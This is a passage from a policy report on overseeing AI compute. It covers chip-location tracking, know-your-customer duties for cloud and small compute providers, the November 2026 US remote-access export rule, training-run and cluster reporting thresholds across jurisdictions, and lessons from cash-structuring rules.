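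Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been less doubtful in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had reacted to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, so Foster is the only source for this. But his account fits the startup's demonstration and CSET's findings, and the claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. The complaint about burden is more serious for small owners, because a university with a hundred chips cannot spread the cost of compliance as widely as a cloud company with a million.

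The Center for AI Safety stresses that, under the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify officials only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The government would not have a record of every chip's location, which should reassure people who fear a government register. But the bill would do little to show how ownership was changing, since each company would see only its own customers.

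### Nvidia's own requirement

Although no law required it, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free software for monitoring groups of GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company described the tool as a way to verify the location and identity of products, and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia presented the requirement as part of a wider program to oversee how people buy, install and access its technology, which includes complying with the new US rule on remote access.

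Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Even if each were three times as fast as an H100, they would make up less than 1 percent of the AI compute sold so far. The new requirement should raise that share considerably. Its effect on smuggling is less clear. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The software resembles the inventory software that CSET judged insufficiently secure, although Nvidia says it also checks GPUs' integrity cryptographically.

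Nvidia's leverage is commercial, so a neocloud that wants its next generation of chips has a strong reason to install the software. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a branch in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt it "by all means" if that helped customers get approval, but also worried about another layer of compliance for honest buyers. Someone who buys used chips from a failed startup and never deals with Nvidia has no commercial reason to install the software.

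The two measures overlap, but neither covers most of the owners that a policy of spreading compute would create.

| Hardware | Chip Security Act (March 2026 text) | Fleet Intelligence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold and kept in the United States | Not covered | Not covered |
| New data center chips sold abroad | Covered if US export controls apply to them | Only Nvidia chips at neoclouds |
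| Chips already abroad | Covered, it seems, when they next change hands | Can run the software, but required only of neoclouds |
| University and company clusters abroad | Covered for new or transferred chips | Not covered unless the owner is a neocloud |
| Most gaming cards | Not covered | Not covered |

The first row matters most because most of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States, and American owners can sell chips to each other without either measure applying. If a hundred startups in Texas pooled their hardware for a training run, neither Nvidia's rule nor the Chip Security Act would require anyone to record who they were.

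## Know-your-customer rules for small compute providers

If one of those Texas startups rents out its chips, it becomes a compute provider, and a know-your-customer (KYC) rule could require it to identify its customers. It probably wouldn't know what those customers rent elsewhere.

### What a provider can learn about a customer

A provider can get a customer's name and address from identity documents and payment details. Finding the beneficial owner, the person or parent company that ultimately controls the customer, takes more work. A company that registered in Singapore last month may have genuine papers and a valid credit card while a parent in Shenzhen controls it through two holding companies. Corporate registers often don't show who the parent is, so a small provider may have to accept whatever the customer tells it.

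A provider can use the chip-hours in its billing records to work out the largest training run that a customer could have done on its machines. At half of peak speed, for example, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100-hours. The same chip-hours might also have gone to thousands of small experiments. A long job with heavy network traffic between the chips and little to the outside looks like training, while requests that arrive from many addresses and drop off at night look like a model serving users. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because most of its chips are generating text, just as they would for users.

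None of this shows what the model is for or what data it is learning from. To find out, the provider would have to inspect the customer's files or programs, which few businesses would accept. Some providers can't inspect them at all. Those that rent out whole machines give the customer control of the software, and encrypted processing can hide a job from the machine's owner.

### From Egan and Heim to the unfinished cloud rule

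Egan and Heim proposed KYC for compute in 2023 partly because a Chinese company that export controls kept from buying an H100 could still rent one. They also thought rules on renting could be more precise than a ban on sales, since officials could limit the quantity rented. Their proposed threshold would change over time and spare developers who weren't working on frontier models. They wanted other countries to adopt similar rules to make it harder for customers to avoid the checks by renting abroad.

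The Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024. American cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, even for a free trial. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but neither requirement would have applied to American customers.

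The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rested on an older order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term, but no final rule seems to have followed. In June 2026, two members of Congress were still calling rented American compute a loophole, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

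Meanwhile, KYC became a condition for some chip sales. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export certain chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials now consider the buyer's KYC procedures for preventing unauthorized remote use of the chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

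The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could ship to it without a license. BIS meant to stop this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19.

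Under the rule, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The company renting the chips doesn't need one. If a data center starts serving such companies later, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the license. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to people who had no part in the original sale. Officials will decide applications case by case.

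Computing power counts as significant above 12 million total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

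With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips. They would cost about $50,000 a day to rent at the price Cruz gives. At half of peak speed, 760 H100s could do about seven times as much computing in 100 days as went into Covenant-72B, and would reach the EU's notification threshold in about ten months.

TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for two years and do twice the computing needed to reach the EU threshold without anyone needing a license. On a plain reading, renting the company 2,000 H100s for one day would require a license, though they could do less than 1 percent of the threshold amount.

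A provider can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate refusal to look into the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. But a provider that made reasonable checks and was still fooled by a well-disguised shell company might not meet the legal definition of knowledge.

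Providers would also have difficulty applying an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A provider can research who owns a customer when the customer signs up, but the exemption depends on what the chips are computing. The provider would have to trust the customer's description or inspect the work.

Shipments in transit on November 19 have until December 21 to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes that research firm's reporting. Data centers already above the limit must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, to continue the service, or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until January 19, and Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how to count toward it key issues for companies to raise.

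A separate part of the rule affects small owners more directly. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, whoever the customers are, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. That exception comes with a reporting duty. A supplier therefore needs a license to export sixty-four chips to a Malaysian startup, but not to export chips for an American cloud company's new campus in Malaysia. This makes it harder to spread ownership to smaller countries.

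The new duty also appears to exclude data centers in the United States, since BIS describes the rule as covering exports to overseas data centers. It depends on where the customer comes from, regardless of what model they are training, so a French or American group could rent 100,000 H100s without this rule requiring anyone to tell the government.

### Counting linked data centers together

An operator might try to stay below the limit by renting a Chinese customer 750 H100s in each of four buildings. To prevent this, the rule combines the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities "networked to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The links can be digital, so the buildings can be in different countries. Together, the four buildings would have about 47 million TPP, almost four times the limit.

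Aggregation works much less well if four independent operators each rent out 750 chips and the customer uses low-communication training to run one job on all 3,000. Officials could argue that the sites were working as a unified whole. But each operator would see only its own machines sending data to an outside address every half hour or so, and might not know that the other three existed. If it didn't know, it would have no duty to seek a license.

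Running a finished model is even easier to divide among sites. Ten data centers can each serve a tenth of the users without exchanging anything, so they may not count as linked. This is a serious gap because BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. Operators can also keep their sites separate on purpose. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, which could simplify compliance and might also keep some sites below the limit.

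### What happens as providers multiply

Neoclouds are already major buyers. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, calculates that neoclouds and leading AI developers together accounted for 44 percent ($47.5 billion) of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data center sales. At a smaller scale, marketplaces such as Vast.ai match individual chip owners with renters, and peer-to-peer networks use software to do the matching.

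| Provider | Who could carry the duty | Cost of checking customers | Who sees a customer's use across providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | The company | Small relative to revenue | Nobody, though the company sees all its own sites |
| Neocloud | The company, with help from its resellers | Affordable | Possibly Nvidia |
| Marketplace | The marketplace | Low if owners share it, prohibitive for each owner alone | The marketplace, for owners who use it |
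| Peer-to-peer network with no operator | Each owner, or businesses around the network | Prohibitive for most owners | Nobody, unless payments are public and someone can attach names to them |

As an illustration, suppose that checking customers takes one employee and some software, costing $200,000 a year. If it kept its chips rented at Cruz's price, a neocloud with 5,000 B200s would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance. Someone with eight B200s rented on the same terms would take in about $438,000 a year and spend nearly half of it on compliance.

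A marketplace solves much of this problem. If it spent $5 million a year on checks for 10,000 such owners, each owner would pay $500 a year. The marketplace also handles the payments, so it can see when one customer rents from fifty owners at once. For KYC purposes, supervising 10,000 owners on one marketplace is about as easy as supervising a single cloud company.

However, the law would have to make the marketplace responsible. The November rule puts the duty on exporters and on the owner, operator or other party making a transfer, and a marketplace that owns no chips might argue that it doesn't fit any of these categories. A home with eight chips may not count as a data center either. The duty would also have to cover competing marketplaces, including those abroad, because customers who wanted to avoid checks would go to a marketplace that didn't require them.

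Some neocloud customers, including Microsoft, rent the capacity on to others. The November rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a neocloud must ask these resellers about their customers. A small neocloud has little power to demand answers from a reseller that provides most of its income.

In a peer-to-peer network with no operator, an owner may know a customer only by a blockchain address. Officials could instead approach the software's developers or the exchanges where owners turn their tokens into ordinary money, as they have with cryptocurrency. Few networks have nobody in charge, though, and even Covenant-72B and Pluralis's training run had organizers.

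In these pooled training runs, the owners supply the compute and the organizer is in effect their customer. A KYC rule would require each owner to check the organizer, whose identity is usually already public, but it would not identify the other owners. Someone who supplies chips in return for a share of the model is both a provider and a customer.

Covenant-72B would also have fallen well below the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP, even if a Chinese company had directed the run. Seventeen participants with eight B200s each have about 4.9 million TPP in total.

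### Sharing records between providers

To catch a customer who divides its rentals among several providers, someone has to add them up. Providers could send each customer's identity and chip-hours to a central office, which would alert officials when a total crossed a threshold. But the more providers there are, the smaller the rentals they would have to report. To find a customer who rents more than 760 H100s split equally among four providers, each provider must report rentals as small as 190 chips. With fifty providers, they would have to report rentals of about 15 chips, roughly two ordinary servers, and the office would collect records on many startups and university laboratories.

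Sharing customer records between providers strengthens the privacy objection to KYC. Some of the largest cloud companies compete with AI startups, and a sudden rise in a startup's chip-hours may show them that it is preparing a new model. A neutral office that collected the records and disclosed only totals above a set threshold would protect the startup better than a direct exchange between companies, but it would still hold sensitive information about people who had done nothing suspicious.

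The office would also have to recognize the same customer under different names. If a customer used a new shell company at each provider, the office would need reliable information about beneficial owners to add up the totals, and that is the information small providers are worst at collecting.

IANS reports that existing US law prevents companies from disclosing customer content or records to the government. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers tied to US adversaries. Moolenaar said the bill would "require" companies to protect their products by verifying who their users are, but IANS describes only voluntary reporting.

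Voluntary reports could help identify customers who behave strangely. They would not produce reliable totals of rented compute, because a provider that rents 15 chips to an ordinary customer who pays on time would have no reason to report the rental.

### Nvidia's demands on neoclouds

Nvidia may be closer than any government to having a central list of customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to give it their customers' names and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements. If the report is right, Nvidia could notice the same name on several neoclouds' lists, which no single neocloud can do.

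Sellers had been increasing pressure for weeks. Before the November rule, Nvidia said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their GPU capacity to Chinese firms. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) instead describes a requirement that at least 51 percent of revenue come from outside China, and quotes the complaint that "It will definitely hurt business". After the rule, distributors told neoclouds they would not supply them if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

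The distributors' policy is much stricter than the law. A Chinese university that rents eight H100s uses about 1 percent of the capacity that would trigger the license requirement, yet a neocloud could lose its chip supply for serving it. Distributors have little reason to make exceptions, since a violation could cost them far more than they would earn from a neocloud's smallest customers.

Nvidia also has financial power over neoclouds. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for the firms it backs. Faisal reports that up to $32 billion of its potential purchasing commitments depend on conditions that include Nvidia's approval. Nvidia also requires official partners to join its monitoring program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

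The reported demands go beyond China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relays a claim that Nvidia told cloud providers they could lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. This should worry people who want to decentralize AI, because dozens of neoclouds could own the chips while one supplier, answerable to its shareholders and to Washington, decided who could rent them.

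Smaller providers are also more exposed to the costs. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, and that banks had put related loans on hold. Google can wait out a delayed order, but a neocloud that borrowed money to build a data center has to keep making payments. Tunguz points out that the largest cloud companies, unlike neoclouds, are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, which gives Nvidia its own reason to be careful.

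Nvidia's leverage also depends on chips being scarce. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* mentions growing questions about a possible glut in 2027, which would leave neoclouds freer to buy elsewhere. Faisal reports that thousands of B300s, bought for data centers that Chinese firms were going to rent, have already reached the resale market. The buyers of those chips may never have to show Nvidia a customer list.

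### Owners who use their own chips

Know-your-customer rules do not cover owners who train on their own chips, whether Google with millions of them or a university with a hundred. The rules can still cover more compute than one would expect from the ownership figures, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. They would no longer cover these companies if they bought their own chips.

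How spreading ownership affects monitoring therefore depends on what the new owners do with their chips. If they rent them out through a few marketplaces, KYC can still work. If they train their own models, the last outsider to check them may be the company that sold them the chips, possibly years earlier.

The operator of a rented hall could fill part of the gap. It knows its tenants' names and bills them for electricity, so it could report any tenant that drew nearly a megawatt, which is what 760 H100s use before cooling. A government would still have to rely on a report from the machines' owner, or from whoever was directing the run, to learn what the machines were computing or whether they were part of a larger run.

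## Reporting rules when hardware and training runs are divided

Some reporting rules apply once a training run reaches a certain size, and others apply once a cluster does. A rule about runs still applies when the hardware is spread among more owners, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is equally large in one building or in five hundred garages. However, officials are less likely to notice the run if the developer doesn't report it. A rule about clusters may stop applying, because each garage can be below a limit that the same chips would exceed in one building.

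### Rules about the size of a training run

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they have to plan and reserve the compute by then. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep checking it during training.

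The notification need only give the amount of compute to two significant figures, with a permitted error of 30 percent, and explain how the provider worked it out. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

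If several groups train separate models and then merge them, the guidelines also require the provider to add up the compute used for all of them, so dividing a run this way does not lower the total. The rule on synthetic data may work less well for joint projects, because providers can leave out the compute used to generate the data if it is publicly accessible. In INTELLECT-2, most of the compute went into generating practice attempts. If an open project published all its attempts, it might be able to argue that most of its compute didn't count, though the guidelines do not discuss that case.

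California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its obligations apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to tell the state that a training run has begun. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

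New York's RAISE Act, which also has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models* explains that every developer above the threshold must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework.

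According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with the same $500 million revenue test that California uses. This spares startups and universities, but a network of volunteers with no revenue would never count as a large developer, however much compute it used.

All these laws rely on developers to report their own figures. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check whether a reported total was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

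### Rules about the size of a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on training runs and computing clusters. The threshold for runs was 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at the speed common in training. Ansari gives the order's minimum networking speed as 100 gigabits per second, while Rahman gives 300, which appears to come from the Commerce Department's later proposed rule for carrying out the order.

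The order counted the machines in each data center separately, so a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would not have had to report either cluster under that measure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to have written procedures for customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, according to LegiPlex's summary. SB 53, the later bill, has no such requirement. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls it "much narrower than its predecessor".

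The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has by far the lowest cluster limit, 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition covers small sites that train one model over ordinary internet connections.

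Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move all its clusters above the limit into declared facilities. It would also submit a register of their locations, chip counts and, where available, chip serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the limit because it fits their thresholds for training runs. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where a run would need approval, but about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. They also wanted a limit that few individuals would exceed and that officials had some chance of enforcing. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

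The treaty would not abolish private ownership. Large data centers could stay where they were, under monitoring. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not consider very burdensome because cloud customers already work that way. But people who want their own hardware so that nobody can cut off their access would lose that protection, even though they would still own the chips.

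### Who is responsible for a joint run

Suppose that a small startup openly organizes a training run and recruits 500 owners in the United States and Europe, each with eight B200 chips. Volunteers have written the training software, and the startup plans to release the finished model for free. If each owner's chips work as fast as those in Covenant-72B, they will perform about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days, so the whole run comes to:

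500 × 3.5 × 10²² = 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is well above the EU's threshold, but the American state laws would apply only after the same machines had been training for about 19 months.

The AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, so the startup would probably have to notify the Commission. The startup might not know in advance how many owners would join, but the software that checks their contributions could keep a running total.

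The guidelines do not discuss people who only lend hardware. Under them, a company that puts a model on the market is its provider even if another company developed the model on its behalf. This suggests that doing part of the technical work does not make someone a provider, so the hardware owners and the volunteers who wrote the software would probably have no duty to notify. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

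The training method could complicate this, because in runs like Covenant-72B every participant holds a complete copy of the model. Any of the 500 owners could publish it before the startup did, perhaps under another name, and lawyers could then argue about who had placed it on the market. The startup would also struggle to meet the act's security requirements while 500 other people held the model and the hardware.

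A release also has to happen "in the course of a commercial activity" to count as placing a model on the market, whether or not the model is free. A startup that gives a model away to attract customers probably meets this condition, but a group of hobbyists might not.

California's wording fits the organizer better. The law covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A startup that announced the run, chose the model and admitted the participants would seem to have initiated the training, even if it owned no chips. If the run reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the startup would be a frontier developer, but without $500 million in revenue it would avoid most of the obligations.

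It is less clear whether each hardware owner has "trained" the model. A court could decide that only the people directing the run trained it. If it decided that the hardware owners did too, a cloud company that lent a few hundred chips might become a large developer with the full set of duties, because its own revenue is above $500 million. Large companies would then have a good reason to stay out of joint runs.

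New York's law raises a similar question because its key definitions are close to California's. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. One contributor in Buffalo might bring the whole run under the law. New York can resolve such questions more easily because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

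The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110 would not have covered this run. The 500 owners together have the equivalent of about 9,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the order's reporting threshold for a single data center.

The proposed treaty would forbid the run, because 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's duties fall on governments, so each country would have to stop the participants in its own territory, and no one would need to identify a single developer. The treaty would also restrict research that makes verification harder, which might include work on low-communication training. These restrictions could therefore apply to the people who wrote the software, even if they had never joined a run.

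The table summarizes the likely answers for a run large enough to fall under all these rules. These answers are inferences from the rules' wording, except for the EU's approach to coordinators and the treaty's duties on governments.

| | EU AI Act | California and New York | Proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Usually the provider | Probably a developer, but not a large one | Its government must stop the run |
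| Authors of the software | Probably no duty | Probably no duty | Possibly subject to research restrictions |
| Hardware owners | Probably no duty, unless one releases the model | Unclear | Their governments must find and monitor the chips |
| A run with no organizer | Unclear, perhaps whoever releases the model | Unclear, perhaps the hardware owners | Governments still have to stop it |

No published run has tested the case in the last row, where nobody coordinates the training. A legislature could decide in advance who is responsible in that case. If every contributor were liable for the whole model, few people would lend a machine, but if none were, an organizer could avoid the law by handing its role to software.

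Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

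Pre-release approval and resident evaluators both work best when one company keeps the model on machines it controls. In the example, an evaluator at the startup's office could read the training logs but couldn't see most of the hardware, and any participant could release the model without approval. Neither measure alone would settle who is responsible for a joint run or whether several small clusters count as one.

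### Rahman's remedies for hidden runs

The startup in the example isn't hiding, so officials would at least know whom to ask. Rahman's remedies are for developers who do hide. These developers could cross the existing training thresholds using scattered hardware that falls below every proposed registration limit, though their costs would rise steeply.

One remedy is to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because memory limits how large a model a small site can work on. Rahman recommends requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and the current draft of the treaty includes this threshold.

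Rahman expects the limit to have little effect on ordinary users, because workstations and typical eight-chip servers have less memory than the limit allows. Servers with eight H100s do fall below it, with 640 gigabytes. But a server with eight B200s has more than twice as much memory and exceeds both the memory limit and the treaty's original speed limit. A research group that bought one such server would have to register it, as would each of the 500 owners in the example.

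Rahman also recommends paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would do something similar for violations of AI chip export rules. Rahman wants a similar program for unauthorized training runs. Such a program would need no new hardware, but a government could not easily protect or reward people who worked on another state's secret project.

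SB 53's whistleblower protections bar a frontier developer from punishing covered employees for reporting concerns to the authorities, or from using contracts to prevent such reports, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Owners who contribute hardware to a joint run are not the organizer's employees, so these protections probably don't cover them, although they may be the first to notice that a run is larger than its organizer admits. Extending the protections to them would impose very little burden.

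Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections. Finding one site can produce evidence of the others. But training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some of their machines, so Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across the suspected network. Inspectors would first need grounds for suspicion, such as a tip, unusual purchases or an incomplete chip registry.

Rahman rejects limiting internet speeds, which would hamper private groups but also burden everyone else, and monitoring internet traffic, which would probably not work. Rahman rates all the recommended measures as less burdensome than these two, but the ratings are Rahman's own judgments, and nobody has yet tried the measures against a hidden training run.

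### The burden of lower thresholds

A lower threshold for training runs would cover more joint projects, but also more universities. A university running 100 H100s at half of peak speed would need more than six years to reach the EU's notification threshold. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under eight months, 10²³ in about 23 days and 10²² in a little over two days.

The EU AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models include having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission first proposed a lower compute threshold for these duties, then raised it to 10²³ FLOP after noticing that several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic or nonprofit researchers. Covenant-72B is above the new threshold, so the duties probably apply to whoever released it if its release in Europe counted as a commercial activity.

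The burden also depends on what a developer has to submit. An EU-style notification takes little work once someone has calculated the compute. If the notification threshold fell to 10²⁴ FLOP and the heavier safety duties stayed at 10²⁵, few universities would be affected. A joint run by about 29 owners with eight B200s each would reach the lower threshold in 100 days, so regulators would learn of runs much smaller than the one in the example.

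The proposed treaty would require far more from much smaller projects. A university that used more than 10²² FLOP to train a model would have to provide all its training code and supervised access to all its data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility. A laboratory that trained a new model every week could spend more time waiting for permission than training. When a joint run is spread across hundreds of sites, it isn't clear which one would count as the training facility.

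Lower thresholds would still miss many projects that improve an existing model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Small owners who add reinforcement learning to an open model will usually use much less than that. Lowering the one-third limit would also affect companies that adapt open models for customer service or medical records, and most of these companies do nothing a regulator needs to know about.

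Cluster limits are harder to adjust. Three ordinary eight-H100 servers in the same building exceed the treaty's limit, so almost every university with a serious AI laboratory would have to register. Scher and colleagues say the limit might even have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. A limit as high as the one in Executive Order 14110 would exempt universities but miss every contributor to a joint run.

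A limit on speed or memory cannot distinguish a university's server from an identical one being used to train part of a much larger model, but the second server's owner usually knows how it is being used. A rule could therefore exempt small clusters used independently and require a report only when their owners join a training run above a certain size. If the run has an organizer, it could file one report for all participants, provided it reports the run's total size truthfully.

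## How other dispersed infrastructure has been overseen

Banks have long worked under a rule that exempts small amounts unless they add up to a large one. A reporting rule for joint training runs would need something similar. Governments have also tried to oversee cryptocurrency, rooftop solar panels, small stocks of nuclear material and encrypted telephones. Each of these had too many owners for officials to watch individually, though none is quite like an AI chip.

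### Cash reports and structuring

Almost everyone holds some cash, so American law puts the duty to report on the businesses that handle it. Banks, casinos and money transmitters must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They must identify both the person making the transaction and anyone that person represents.

Someone can stay below the reporting threshold by depositing $9,000 today and $9,000 tomorrow. In 1986 Congress made this a crime, called structuring, even when the money is legal. The Treasury then required each bank to add up a customer's transactions across its branches, and later to report customers who seemed to be structuring. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counts more than 900,000 reported structuring activities a year from 2019 to 2023.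 Police officials told the auditors that the threshold is useful partly because criminals who try to stay below it behave in ways that give them away.

Structuring compute rentals, or splitting them to stay below a reporting threshold, could also expose the customers doing it if someone could see all the rentals. But adding up small transactions requires records of many harmless ones. One large bank told GAO that it identifies people who make cash transactions of $500 or more, a twentieth of the reporting threshold, in case their transactions later add up to a reportable total. A compute office looking for customers who split their rentals among fifty providers would face the same problem.

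Punishing structuring also hurt people who had done little wrong. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that about nine-tenths of the structuring seizures it sampled involved money from legal sources. A university might split its work among cloud providers because one ran out of chips, so a law against compute structuring would have to depend on intent, which is hard to prove.

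Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal. That figure is a rough guide to usefulness, since investigators can open a report without reading it and can see some details without opening it. An estimated 91 percent of the agencies with direct access considered the reports important. The reports can be important even though few are opened, because investigators mostly search them for the names of people they already suspect, and nobody knows in advance which reports will matter.

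A register of small chip owners might be useful in the same way, by helping officials trace the participants in a training run they had already heard about. It would be less likely to provide early warning, which is the main reason for monitoring compute. The tax agency's criminal investigators traced only about 35 cases a year to cash reports, and 64 percent of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently with reports of suspicious activity instead.

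*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. It cites a case in which one bank's report helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Banks might well notice if a company with no history in computing suddenly bought 10,000 chips, but a startup's purchase of 64 chips for $1.6 million would look much like any other equipment purchase.

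The $10,000 threshold has been the same since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that a threshold adjusted this way would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent every year since 2014. A compute threshold goes out of date much faster. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year, as Rahman assumes, then:

1.37^6.3 ≈ 7.3

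The cost of reaching a fixed FLOP threshold would therefore fall as much in just over six years as the real value of $10,000 fell in 51 years.

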